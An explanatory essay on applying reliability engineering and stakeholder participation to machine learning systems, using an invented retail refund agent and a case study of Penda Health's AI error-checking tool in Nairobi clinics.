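# Designing and testing machine learning systems for reliability, with the people who know and use them

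## What reliability means, and what changes when software is learned from data

Reliability engineering deals with making systems that do their job without failing, and with estimating how often they will fail. Engineers developed its methods for aircraft, power plants, electronics and, later, conventional software. They define what counts as a failure, look for the ways each part can go wrong, test under harsher conditions than normal, and record what breaks in use so that they can fix the cause. Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. These systems now answer customers, read medical records and drive cars, and engineers have begun to apply the older methods to them. Much of this approach still works, but parts of it need changing.

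### Reliability, robustness and safety

Reliability is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The American National Standards Institute defines software reliability in much the same way. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply this definition to language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. They measure the period in future tasks, whereas a pump engineer would measure it in hours.

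The following example, including its figures, is invented. A retailer runs an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions through software tools as well as writing replies. The agent is a language model with access to the retailer's systems, and it handles 10,000 refund requests a day. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund, the agent looks up the order, reads the refund policy and decides whether the request qualifies. It then issues the refund through the payment system, declines the request, or passes the customer to a human employee.

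Suppose the agent gets 99.99 per cent of requests right, so that on average one of its 10,000 daily requests goes wrong. If failures are independent, the chance of a full day without one is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37 per cent. The chance of a week without one, which is the agent's one-week reliability, is about 1 in 1,100. Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a fixed set of examples, whereas reliability is a forecast about future use and depends on how long that use lasts and what customers ask (engineers call the mix of requests the operational profile). Assuming independence is a simplification, because an agent with memory or tools can carry a mistake from one task into the next. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues therefore restrict their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session.

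The stated conditions matter as much as the number. Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), a book on accidents in complex systems, gives the example of a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. Nobody would say the brakes failed, because they weren't designed to stop a car in that distance. For the refund agent, the conditions might be that the messages are in English, come from real customers and are about orders in the database, and that the payment system is running. Engineers call these conditions the operating envelope.

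Robustness is how well a system keeps working when inputs, tools or surroundings differ from the normal ones, whether by chance or by an adversary's choice. A customer might test the agent's robustness by accident, by writing half in Spanish, or on purpose, by pasting in a forged note from head office. An agent can be reliable inside its envelope and close to useless just outside it. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that a robust system should limit the harm it does to people in unexpected settings, a condition that overlaps with safety.

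Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and a system can be reliable without being safe or safe without being reliable. Leveson describes a chemical plant that reliably makes its product while releasing toxic material into the neighbourhood. Similarly, the refund agent could pay every valid refund on time but give a customer's home address to anyone who supplies an order number. A fail-safe system, by contrast, may fail often, but into a harmless state. An agent that halted all payments whenever the payment system responded oddly would be unreliable, but it would pay no money to the wrong people. The two goals can also conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often but does more damage when it does, because it bursts at a higher pressure.

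Some accidents happen without any part breaking. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because its legs produced a signal as they unfolded, and the descent software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines. The software met its requirements. Leveson concludes from cases like this that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a similar case with AI, in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing. None of the components appears to have failed when each is examined separately.

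### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, words that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service that users receive departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. A fault is dormant until it produces an error, and many errors never reach the user.

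Suppose the retailer cut its return period from 60 days to 30, and somebody left the old policy in the agent's document store. The old document is a dormant fault. When the agent's search retrieves it and the agent works from the wrong rule, that is an error. If the payment system separately refuses refunds on orders older than 30 days, the customer gets a correct refusal and the error goes no further. Without that check, the agent pays the refund and the service has failed. People could blame the leftover document, the search that ranked it first, or the missing check. The definition allows any of these answers, since a fault is whatever cause the investigators settle on.

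According to Avižienis and colleagues, a service can fail either because it breaks its specification, the statement of what the system should do, or because the specification did not adequately describe the job. Leveson uses a narrower definition, under which a component that meets its requirements has not failed, however bad the result, and there can be no failure where nobody has stated or assumed any requirements. The choice of definition makes little practical difference for a pressure valve, but it matters for a learned system, whose specification always has gaps. The narrower definition would leave a lot of plainly bad behaviour out of the failure count, and only a separate safety analysis would catch it. The wider definition suits learned systems better, although it leads to some disputes about what the job was.

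### How training replaces the rules

A programmer who coded the refund decision by hand would write rules, such as "if the order is less than 30 days old and the item arrived damaged, pay." To train a model instead, a developer collects examples that each pair an input with the desired output, such as past requests with the decisions that experienced staff made. The model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. A training program runs an example through the function, measures the gap between the output and the desired output, adjusts the parameters to shrink the gap, and repeats this over the whole collection, often many times. Developers of language models do this first with ordinary text, where the desired output is the next word or piece of a word, and then with examples and ratings of good answers. The retailer would probably rent such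 a model from another company and add written instructions (the prompt), documents and tools.

*Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) is an interview in which Kohli, then a principal scientist at the AI company DeepMind, explains what follows from this. Developers used to specify how a program should do something. With training, they specify what it should do, and the training process finds a way to do it. But the examples never specify this completely, so many different functions fit them equally well and give different answers in other cases. If none of the retailer's examples involves a gift that one person bought and another wants to return, the examples don't determine what the agent will do with one. For Kohli, the hard question is therefore generalisation, meaning whether the trained system has captured what the developer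 had in mind or has only memorised the examples.

Checking that a model reproduces its own training examples is easy and shows little. Kohli was nearly as wary of benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models, because a high score on a data set does not mean the problem behind it has been solved. He compared testing with interviewing a person. An interviewer can learn a lot from a few answers because both people are human and the interviewer has a fair idea of how the candidate thinks. Testers lack that background knowledge about a neural network, the type of function behind most current models. An image classifier with very high accuracy may label a school bus an ostrich after a slight change to the picture. Kohli's team was therefore working on ways to reason about whole sets of inputs at once.

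He was talking mainly about systems that learn from labelled examples, and he called examples alone a very poor form of teaching. People explain tasks to each other in words and rely on concepts they share. Language-model agents now take instructions in words too, so the retailer can write "refund damaged goods within 30 days" and get roughly that behaviour. The instruction provides much of the specification, but somebody still has to decide whether a dented box counts as damage, and only testing will show whether the model applies "damaged" as the staff would.

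### Parallels with ordinary software

Kohli was still fairly optimistic because of the history of software. Windows once crashed so often that its blue error screen became famous. He told Wiblin and Harris that after two or three decades of work on testing and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program has a given property), people expect operating systems to fail very rarely. He gave no failure rates, but few people who used a computer in the 1990s would disagree with him.

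Kohli's more interesting parallel is the halting problem. Logicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Engineers nonetheless have good termination analysis tools, which can prove that many of the programs people actually run will stop. Kohli expected that guarantees would likewise be possible for neural networks used in practice, even if the general problem can't be solved.

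Kohli's other lesson was that either nature or an adversary will find a known defect, even though developers are tempted to think nobody will, and that the developer suffers the consequences in both cases. At 10,000 requests a day, a defect that one message in 50,000 triggers by accident will turn up about every five days. A customer who works out which message triggers it can send that message every time and post it on a forum.

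Wiblin objected that Windows 98 at least stopped when it went wrong, whereas a learned system may carry on doing the wrong thing with nobody noticing until later. Kohli did not accept the distinction, because ordinary programs also misbehave without stopping. He is right that the difference is one of degree, but it looks large. Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, asked 30 practitioners to pick their five main problems with models in production. The most common choice, picked by 19, was silent failure, where a model gives a wrong output with no error or warning. The researchers recruited this small sample through their contacts and online forums, so the ranking deserves more weight than the exact numbers.

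Pan and colleagues cite two public incidents of this kind of silent failure, in which nothing crashed. Air Canada's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and a Deloitte report for the Australian government contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently generated by AI.

### Which methods carry over

Pan and colleagues go through existing reliability engineering methods one at a time and ask how each changes when the system is an AI. The table summarizes their answers.

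| Classical method | With an AI system | What needs reinterpreting |
|---|---|---|
| Time-indexed reliability: the probability of no failure up to a given time | The system does its intended job, inside a stated envelope, for a stated period | The job includes reasoning steps, tool calls, retrieval of documents and coordination |
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a table of the ways each part can fail; and a running log of failures and fixes | An AI version of the table; a classified record of incidents with corrective actions | Failures also arise at interfaces, in memory and in the agent's conduct; incident stories need a count of total use |
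| Accelerated testing: harsh conditions that bring failures on sooner | More tasks per hour, corrupted or hostile inputs, faulty surroundings | Stresses are reworded queries, unbalanced training data and planted traps |
| Statistical process control: watching measurements for a change | Watching scores, or numerical summaries of inputs, for a shift | Successive inputs depend on each other, which upsets the standard tests |
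| Recurrent-event models: failures that keep happening to the same unit | Repeated misclassifications, module errors, exits from self-driving mode | Exposure can be miles, task-hours or tool calls; counts vary more than simple models allow |
| Reliability growth: tracking improvement as engineers fix faults | Retraining, policy revision and tighter checks as the fixes | A change of software or policy is a repair |
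| Reliability case: a written argument with evidence | The same, with triggers for renewing the evidence | Evidence expires when the model, documents or tools change |

Engineers stress a machine in testing with heat, vibration or load. The equivalents for the refund agent are paraphrased complaints, a changed document collection, a tool that times out, or hostile text planted where the agent will read it. After running a circuit hot for a month, an engineer can often use a physical law to convert that month into years of normal ageing, but nobody has a comparable law for converting a thousand paraphrased complaints into months of normal use.

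Repair used to mean replacing a worn part, such as a bearing, which left the rest of the machine unchanged. With machine learning, it may mean retraining the model, rewriting the policy or tightening a check on payments. Retraining can change parameters that every answer depends on, so it may worsen behaviour that was fine before.

Exposure is the amount of use in which failures could have occurred, and without it a count of failures means very little. If the agent handles 10,000 requests a day, forty wrong refunds in a day would be one in 250 requests, while forty in a year would be about one in 91,000. The unit of exposure matters too. An hour at three in the morning with no customers should not count as evidence that the agent is reliable, and a request that needs twelve tool calls has more chances to go wrong than one that needs two.

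Pan and colleagues conclude from this mapping that a reliability engineer "does not need a new statistical method to begin". They may be right, but their worked cases are self-driving cars on public roads, an image classifier under attack, and simulated perception modules for vehicles. None is an agent that uses tools, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet collected the field records engineers would need to fit these models to agents. The table is therefore only a reasoned proposal for the refund agent. Leveson would also object to the FMEA row. FMEA works upwards from the failure of single parts, and she considers it unsuitable for safety analysis because an accident like the lander's involves no failed part. The AI version partly addresses her objection by including interfaces and conduct.

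### Where learned systems differ

When a conventional program pays a wrong refund, a programmer can usually trace the error to the instruction responsible, change it and run the program again. A learned model's wrong answer comes from a great many parameters acting together, and no single one of them is wrong. In the survey by Abdelkader and colleagues, 20 of the 30 practitioners listed unexplainable outputs among their five main difficulties in building models into software, more than listed any other difficulty. Ten listed the problem that existing testing and debugging tools do not apply to machine learning components. Each practitioner could choose only five difficulties, so some of the other 20 may well agree.

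The agent's behaviour also shifts when data, prompts or tools change, even if nobody touches its code. For example, the retailer might start selling furniture and get questions about it, a manager might edit two sentences of the prompt, or the supplier might update the rented model on its own timetable. Pan and colleagues therefore apply a strict rule that test results support a reliability claim only for the exact configuration tested. Under this rule, each change to a prompt, policy, model or tool requires a written record and a retest of whatever it affects. A retailer that edits its prompt every week would need tests it can run every week.

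Finally, there is no complete specification. Plenty of ordinary software lacks one too, but an engineer can read the code to see what it will do in each case and ask whether anybody wanted that. With a trained model, the gaps stay hidden until someone makes a request that the specification doesn't cover. Kohli thought this was a more serious obstacle than the mathematics of verification because, as he told Wiblin and Harris, "you can only verify what you can specify". Engineers can't fill the gaps on their own. For example, staff who have settled refund requests for years know more than the people who train the model about whether the retailer should refund a gift without a receipt.

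## Choosing whom to involve and what they can decide

An engineer who wants to know what the refund agent should do about a gift without a receipt has to ask somebody. Teams often ask whoever sits nearby, or show customers a nearly finished product when little can still change. A more deliberate procedure has five steps:

1. List the people who build, buy, use and oversee the system, and those it affects.
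2. Write down what each group knows that the developers do not.
3. Choose the stage of the work at which that knowledge can still change something, and a method that will bring it out.
4. Settle how much each group can decide, and tell its members before they start.
5. Record what changed as a result.

### Listing the groups

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) quotes an international engineering standard that defines a stakeholder as any person or organisation with "a right, share, claim, or interest in a system". By this definition, the refund agent has many stakeholders. The retailer's engineers and the company that rents out the model build it, and the head of customer service buys it. Customers use it, as do the refund staff who take over its difficult cases. The finance team, the privacy officer and the consumer regulator oversee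 it. It also affects people who never deal with it, such as someone who received the cracked kettle as a present, or a small business that sells through the retailer's website and has to cover refunds on its own goods.

Developers easily overlook people whose connection to a system is indirect. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, use the term "secondary stakeholders" for people who influence AI systems but have no direct contract with one. They interviewed 12 people for about an hour each: three researchers, three developers, three activists and three data workers, who supply, label or moderate the material that models learn from. Ajmani and colleagues describe meaningful participation as three steps, each depending on the one before. People first need enough information to decide whether to take part, then a real chance to refuse, and finally agency,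 the capacity to shape what comes of their contribution.

Several interviewees never got past the first or second step. A volunteer moderator of an online community knew her work was being used to train language models and objected to it, but she could stop it only by leaving the community. A paid content moderator did not realise her work was training an AI system, and the material was far more violent than the samples at her job interview. A mental health specialist who labelled therapy sessions had a much better experience. She knew what the labels were for, and her company let her swap any session she found too distressing.

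Ajmani and colleagues sort these experiences into three types: the reluctant data contributor, the unsupported activist and the well-intentioned practitioner. The practitioners could inform and consult people in a workshop, but they had no way to do this with everyone whose posts made up a data set. One wrote articles for the public about language models and called the effort "hollow" because nothing guaranteed that the right people would read them. Interviewees suggested asking people to opt in before their data is used and giving projects more time. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through researchers' chat groups, advocacy mailing lists and moderators' forums, which probably attracted people with grievances, so the interviews are good evidence of what can go wrong but not of how often it happens.

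The retailer's employees whose past decisions became examples for the agent are in a similar position. They have employment contracts, but perhaps nobody told them that their decisions would be used this way. Telling them is fairer and could also make the agent more reliable, because they know which decisions it should not copy, such as those from a frantic December when managers told everyone to approve whatever came in.

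### Knowledge, legitimacy and adoption

Developers involve people for at least three reasons, and each calls for different people. The most obvious is domain knowledge, meaning facts about the work that the developers lack. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) describes planners in Denver who noticed that local shops overcharged poor residents and concluded that the residents needed consumer education. The residents pointed out that the shopkeepers also gave credit and advice, and often ran the only place nearby that would cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead of lessons. *Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same danger in algorithms that help decide where to place children in care. Developers who leave out caseworkers, foster families and the young people themselves can build something that harms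 the children.

People might have a right to a say in decisions that bind them, even if the developers already knew everything relevant. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) make this argument about legitimacy from democratic theory in *Position*, with examples such as loans and university admissions. The argument is weaker for a retailer's customers, who can usually shop elsewhere, than for a small business that gets most of its sales through the retailer's website and can't easily leave.

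The third reason is that people are more willing to use a system they helped to shape. Scandinavian trade unions and researchers developed participatory design in the 1970s, when workers feared that computers would replace or deskill them. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) reports that workers who had influence over the new technology resisted it less. Large American companies took up the method for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s to get better products faster and at lower cost. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) points out that their use of the method did not need to benefit the workers who took part and seldom gave them any power.

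A few very experienced people may provide enough domain knowledge, and they don't need to be typical of any group. People involved to provide legitimacy have to be accountable to the group they represent, ideally because its members chose them. Adoption depends on the people who will work with the system every day, including those who dislike the idea. A retailer that invites its best refund employee to a workshop may learn a great deal, but it can't claim to have consulted its customers. An elected panel of customers would represent them but know very little about refund fraud.

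### Choosing a stage and a method, and recording the result

The earlier people are involved, the more they can change. While the retailer is still choosing the problem, refund staff can argue that the agent should only draft decisions for a person to approve. While the team is writing requirements, staff can point out what the written policy leaves out. People who label examples can settle whether a dented box counts as damage, and people who help design the tests can supply awkward requests they remember. Just before release, there is usually only time to fix wording, set limits or delay the launch. Incident review comes after something has gone wrong, but the customer and employee involved may be the only people who know what led up to it.

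*Co-Producing AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) proposes involving people at every stage, from defining the problem to maintaining the finished system. The process would begin with interviews and workshops, followed by sessions in which participants walk through scenarios and try out prototypes. Participants would then review data summaries and error reports during development, test the system before release, and take part in regular audits afterwards. The proposal is based on a literature review and four workshops in Montréal with 20 researchers, industry practitioners and advocates. Nobody has yet tried the full process on a real system.

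People can't always say what they know, so the method of consulting them should be chosen with some care. An interview with a refund employee will bring out the rules she is aware of. An observer who sits beside her for a morning may notice that she checks the warehouse records before refusing a refund, a habit so automatic that she would never think to mention it. Workshops are useful when groups need to hear each other, for example when finance and customer service disagree about what the policy means. Expert review suits questions with a specialist answer, such as what privacy law allows the agent to disclose. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make the system misbehave, and the retailer's fraud investigators would be good at it.

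Surveys cost little, but they can mislead when respondents don't know what is on offer. Arnstein describes survey after survey in which poor mothers ranked small playgrounds first among their wishes. Most of them did not know their options and assumed that a small request had a better chance of being granted. She suspected that they would have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was possible. Similarly, a retailer that asks customers whether they want faster refunds will hear "yes", but it won't learn whether they would accept a day's delay in exchange for fewer wrongly refused refunds.

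The record can be short. For each finding, it should give the source and either the decision that changed and the test that now checks it, or the reason for changing nothing and the name of the person who decided. Mushkani and colleagues recommend keeping such records under version control, as programmers do with code, so that anyone can trace a design choice back to the discussion behind it. An invented entry might read: "Observation of refund staff, 12 March. They check dispatch before refusing. Agent now reads dispatch records; test 41 added." If the record is still empty after three workshops, the retailer is not using people's time well.

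### How much power each group gets

Attendance figures don't measure whether participants could change the outcome. Arnstein, a former chief adviser on citizen participation for the American urban programme Model Cities, ranked participation on a ladder of eight rungs by how much power people have over the result. The table lists the rungs from top to bottom, with invented equivalents for the refund agent.

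| Rung | What participants can do | With the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Run the programme | Customers own the shop and manage the agent |
| 7. Delegated power | Outvote the officials | Customers and sellers hold most seats on the board that sets refund policy |
| 6. Partnership | Negotiate and strike bargains | Staff and managers must both agree to any change in the prompt |
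| 5. Placation | Advise, while others decide | Two customers sit on a board of ten |
| 4. Consultation | Give opinions, with no assurance that anyone will act on them | Customers fill in a survey |
| 3. Informing | Receive information | A notice announces the agent |
| 2. Therapy | Submit to a cure for their attitudes | Staff who object attend a course on embracing change |
| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names | A customer panel approves a finished design for the press release |

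She called the bottom two rungs non-participation, the middle three tokenism and the top three citizen power. Her account of a public meeting in New Haven shows how consultation can become a sham. An official told a large, mostly hostile crowd that the meeting was an example of participation in planning. To prove it, he asked for a show of hands on each part of the plan, such as whether people favoured a health clinic. Nobody from the neighbourhood had helped draw up the plan.

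Arnstein admitted that the ladder was a simplification. Describing real programmes might take 150 rungs, and neither the powerful nor the powerless is a single bloc. The ladder also leaves out the obstacles on each side, such as racism and paternalism among officials, and a lack of organisation and technical knowledge in poor neighbourhoods. A higher rung is not always more useful. The Denver residents were only consulted, but they changed the plan because the planners listened.

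How much power participants need therefore depends on why they are involved. Consultation can be enough to gather domain knowledge, provided that somebody acts on it. Legitimacy requires powers that participants can enforce even when the company would prefer to ignore them. *The urban right to AI* (2026), a paper on how cities govern AI, recommends rights to audit a system and agreed triggers for pausing it. For example, the retailer could let a panel of refund staff suspend automatic payments for a day if the panel finds three wrong refunds of the same kind.

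### What companies do in practice

Kallina, Bohné and Singh studied whether the ways companies already involve people achieve what advocates of responsible AI hope for. They began with 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including UN agencies, governments, research institutes and campaign groups, and excluded guidance from companies. They identified five expected benefits in these documents. Twenty-six organisations expected involvement to shift decision-making power towards the people AI affects, and 26 expected it to improve understanding of the setting in which a system will work. Twenty-two expected it to help anticipate risks, 16 to increase public understanding and trust, and 15 to let outsiders scrutinise and monitor systems.

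The researchers then surveyed 130 AI practitioners about their reasons for involving stakeholders, and interviewed ten of them. The reasons chosen in the survey included understanding stakeholders' needs (58 per cent), understanding their concerns (52 per cent), usability (48 per cent) and a better fit with customers' expectations (41 per cent). Fewer (28 per cent) chose legal requirements, but these mattered a lot to those who did. Only 14 per cent chose public trust, and 11 per cent chose giving agency to the people the system affects.

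Kallina and colleagues conclude that commercial interests are the main motive for involving people. The survey answers alone don't establish this, since a developer can want to understand people's concerns for unselfish reasons. The interviews are stronger evidence, because nine of the ten interviewees described involvement as a way to meet the needs of clients or the market. One, who had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, summed up his managers' attitude as "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit".

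Kallina and colleagues found that end users took part in 58 per cent of cases and domain experts in 23 per cent. Although 32 per cent of respondents expected their system to affect people who do not use it, only 11 per cent involved any such people. Similarly, 28 per cent expected to affect the general public, but only 4 per cent involved it. The study also tested whether practitioners were more likely to involve a group that they expected to affect, and found no significant difference, but the numbers are too small for that to mean much. Going by their percentages, 3 of the 37 respondents who expected to affect the public involved it, compared with 2 of the other 93.

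Most outsiders also became involved late. The most common methods were trying out prototypes (42 per cent) and usability testing (41 per cent), which both require something to test. None of the ten interviewees had set a system's objective with its users or the people it would affect, although three had used outside views to check an objective that management had already chosen. Eight saw possible conflicts between their organisation's commercial interests and what stakeholders might tell them, and seven saw possible conflicts with the personal beliefs of managers or colleagues.

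The sample has clear limits. Ninety-nine of the 130 respondents came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. It had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers filtered for related skills such as coding and relied on people's own answers about their AI experience. A quarter had worked on AI systems for less than a year, 82 per cent were men, and 84 per cent lived in Europe. The interviewees were volunteers from the survey. Kallina and colleagues suspect that the study attracted people who already cared about involving stakeholders, and that practice elsewhere may therefore be worse. This is plausible and fits an earlier study of commercial AI laboratories, *Going public* (2023), in which even practitioners who favoured public participation had rarely seen it at work, and often blamed a lack of time and money. The exact percentages shouldn't be given much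 weight, but a gap of 28 to 4 probably isn't an accident of sampling.

The findings are less discouraging for reliability than for democracy. Kallina and colleagues judge that current practice does almost nothing to shift power or build public trust, but makes a medium contribution to understanding the setting and anticipating risks, at least for people who matter to revenue. A company with purely commercial motives still has good reason to find failures that annoy its customers, but it will tend to miss those that affect other people, who have no easy way to report them.

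### Objections to participation

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) argues that people already participate in machine learning on a huge scale, mostly as free labour. Photographers and website owners supplied the pictures in ImageNet, a data set on which developers trained and compared image classifiers for years. Internet users label photographs when they solve puzzles to prove they are human. Hospital staff work around the flaws in new systems. Much of this happens without consent, acknowledgement or pay, and a company that invites "the community" to contribute ideas may simply be collecting more free labour.

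As a partial remedy, Sloane and colleagues suggest treating participation as work, asking for consent, letting people withdraw and paying those who accept. The retailer can easily do this for staff and invited customers. It is harder to do for a customer who has to write three times before the agent understands her. She is testing the system without pay, and the best the retailer can offer her is a quick way to reach a human being. The paper also claims, more radically, that genuinely just design may be impossible in a company that exists to extract value. Running better workshops would not overcome that objection, but the retailer still has reason to ask refund staff what the policy leaves out, even if the resulting system isn't just.

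Critics also object that participation lets managers justify decisions they have already made. Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing". They note that when cities require workshops before granting permits, organisers may hold them for show and ignore what they hear. One practitioner interviewed by Kallina and colleagues felt pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The best defence is to announce in advance which decisions are still open and to publish a record of what changed. This won't stop a determined manager, but it makes the pretence easier to spot. If everything important is already decided, it is better to tell people so than to consult them.

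Cost is a fair objection. A participant in workshops run by Mushkani and colleagues said that monthly meetings could continue only if the budget covered childcare and travel. But failing to consult people can cost more. Suppose, using invented figures, that six refund employees each spend eight hours helping to write requirements, 48 hours in all, and identify a misunderstanding that would have affected one request in 200. At 10,000 requests a day, that is 50 wrong decisions a day. If each takes 15 minutes to correct, the retailer saves 12.5 hours of work a day and recovers the 48 hours within four days. If the employees find no problems, the retailer doesn't recover that time. Mushkani and colleagues cite studies in which frontline users improved systems or uncovered hidden risks, but they concede that nobody has shown that their full programme reduces harm or is worth its cost.

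Consultation costs also grow with scale. Sloane and colleagues observe that companies may pay for consultation early on and then expect the product to spread to new places at no extra expense, although the people consulted knew only the first place. Test results are similarly limited, because they hold only inside the operating envelope. If the retailer opens in another country, it should consult and test again. Elmqvist and colleagues accept that no community process can realistically shape the training of the largest models, which can cost more than a billion dollars, and concentrate on what developers build on top of them. For the retailer, that means the prompt, documents, tools and checks, where most refund rules belong.

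Finally, groups disagree. Mihalcea and colleagues list reconciling competing values among the main difficulties of participatory AI, and Elmqvist and colleagues acknowledge that workplaces are full of conflicts that design cannot solve. Some disagreements are about facts, as in Denver, and more information settles them. Others are conflicts of interest, as when customers want refunds at once and the small businesses that pay for them want time to object. Mushkani and colleagues suggest neutral facilitators, enough time for everyone to speak, and voting. These measures can make a compromise easier to accept but can't guarantee one. If the groups don't reach one, somebody with authority has to choose, and the record should show who chose and which group lost.

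### Questions for the refund agent

A tester can use a group's answer once it specifies what the agent must do in a situation the tester can create. The answers below are invented.

| Group | Question | Answer | Requirement to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers (build) | What could change without your knowledge? | The supplier may update the model | If the model version differs from the tested one, the agent sends every request to staff |
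| Head of customer service (buys) | Which mistake would make you switch the agent off? | Paying the same refund twice | When the payment tool times out and the agent retries, total refunds never exceed the price paid |
| Refund staff (use) | Where do you depart from the written policy? | For a gift without a receipt, we find the order and offer store credit | In 50 such requests, the agent offers credit or passes the case to staff, and never reveals the price |
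| Customers (use) | What do you do after a wrong refusal? | Write again in different words | Five wordings of the same facts get the same decision, and a request for a person always reaches one |
| Privacy officer (oversees) | What must the agent never disclose? | A home address to someone who has only an order number | In 500 attempts by red teamers, the agent discloses no address |
| Small businesses on the website (affected) | How does a wrong refund hurt you? | We lose the money and find out weeks later | The seller receives a notice with the reason within an hour, and the payment waits 24 hours for an objection |
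| Staff whose decisions became examples (secondary) | Which decisions should the agent not copy? | Those from the December rush | The training examples contain none from those weeks, and the agent refuses test requests that staff wrongly approved then |

The sellers' 24 hours disadvantage customers, so the head of customer service would have to approve that row and sign the record. The staff's answer about gifts also needs checking with several employees, because it may reflect one person's habit rather than the shop's practice. Users may revise their answers once they have a working system, as clinicians in Kenya did with a tool that checks for medical errors. The seven rows are not a complete definition of failure, which would also have to cover dangers that none of these people thought to mention.

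## What clinicians changed in a medical error-checking tool

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, which see more than 1,000 patients a day. Most patients see a clinical officer, who diagnoses and prescribes without a doctor present. Clinical officers have three years of academic training and a year's internship. In 2024 Penda gave them AI Consult, a tool that sends the notes from a visit, without the patient's name, to a large language model and returns comments on possible mistakes. Penda rebuilt the tool a year later, after seeing how clinicians used it. Researchers have since run two large comparisons of clinicians with and without it.

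### A tool that waited for requests

Before it tried a language model, Penda used decision trees that reminded clinicians of the national guidelines. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that within a year, adherence to those guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40 per cent to over 90 per cent. But the trees covered only some common conditions. A language model could comment on nearly anything a clinical officer sees, which may include a newborn with a fever and an adult with chest pain in the same hour.

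In the first version of AI Consult, the clinician pressed a button during the visit and chose what kind of feedback she wanted. Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases and scored each answer from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The team gave 64 answers a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and one visit had too few notes to judge. It found no unsafe answers, and Penda kept developing the tool.

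*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger review with less reassuring results. Trained physicians examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024, all containing the longest of the tool's four kinds of answer. They found potentially harmful advice in 115 records (7.8 per cent) and considered it a major safety concern in 37. If the audit's answers had been harmful at that rate, the chance of finding none in 99 would have been about 1 in 3,000, so luck doesn't explain the difference. The physicians probably applied a stricter standard than the quality team, which was checking its own employer's tool, and the audit may have included more of the shorter answers.

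Some mistakes came from a lack of local knowledge. The model read "FGC" as female genital circumcision, but Penda's clinicians use it to mean "fair general condition". It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95 per cent as abnormal, although Nairobi is about 1,800 metres above sea level. Clinicians did not reliably filter out bad advice. Of the 115 harmful recommendations, 67 reached the final notes at least in part. Follow-up found no patients harmed by these recommendations. Clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. The physicians had safety concerns about 37 per cent of the initial notes, but in 62 per cent of all visits the clinician changed nothing in response to the tool.

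In many other visits the clinician never pressed the button. Korom and colleagues report that clinicians used the first version in about 60 per cent of visits, but the system logs show a lower average. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) counted 258,106 visits between February and October 2024. Clinicians used the tool in 21.7 per cent of them, with use rising from 4 to 47 per cent over the period. The 60 per cent figure probably describes later months or the keener clinics.

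Obong'o and colleagues also gathered the views of 42 staff. Clinicians tended to decide whether to use the tool after hearing the patient's initial account, and they skipped it when the case looked familiar. This saves time, but a clinician can be wrong about a case she thinks she recognises, and a tool that runs only on request can't help her then. Early users had complained that the answers were too long for a busy clinic. Penda added a one-paragraph version, which accounted for 61 per cent of all uses.

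### Two earlier tools that did badly in the clinic

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes earlier problems of this kind with a Google system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The system had been very accurate in the laboratory, but nurses in Thai clinics often took the photographs in rooms that they could not darken, and in its first six months the system rejected 21 per cent of the images as too poor to grade. Patients with nothing wrong could be sent to a distant hospital because their image was rejected. Slow internet connections also held up the queue. In 2022, however, a prospective study in Thailand's national screening programme found the system's accuracy comparable to that of specialists.

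The other case is a model from Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, that warned hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on records from a Michigan hospital. The model missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and still raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospitalised patients. The news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

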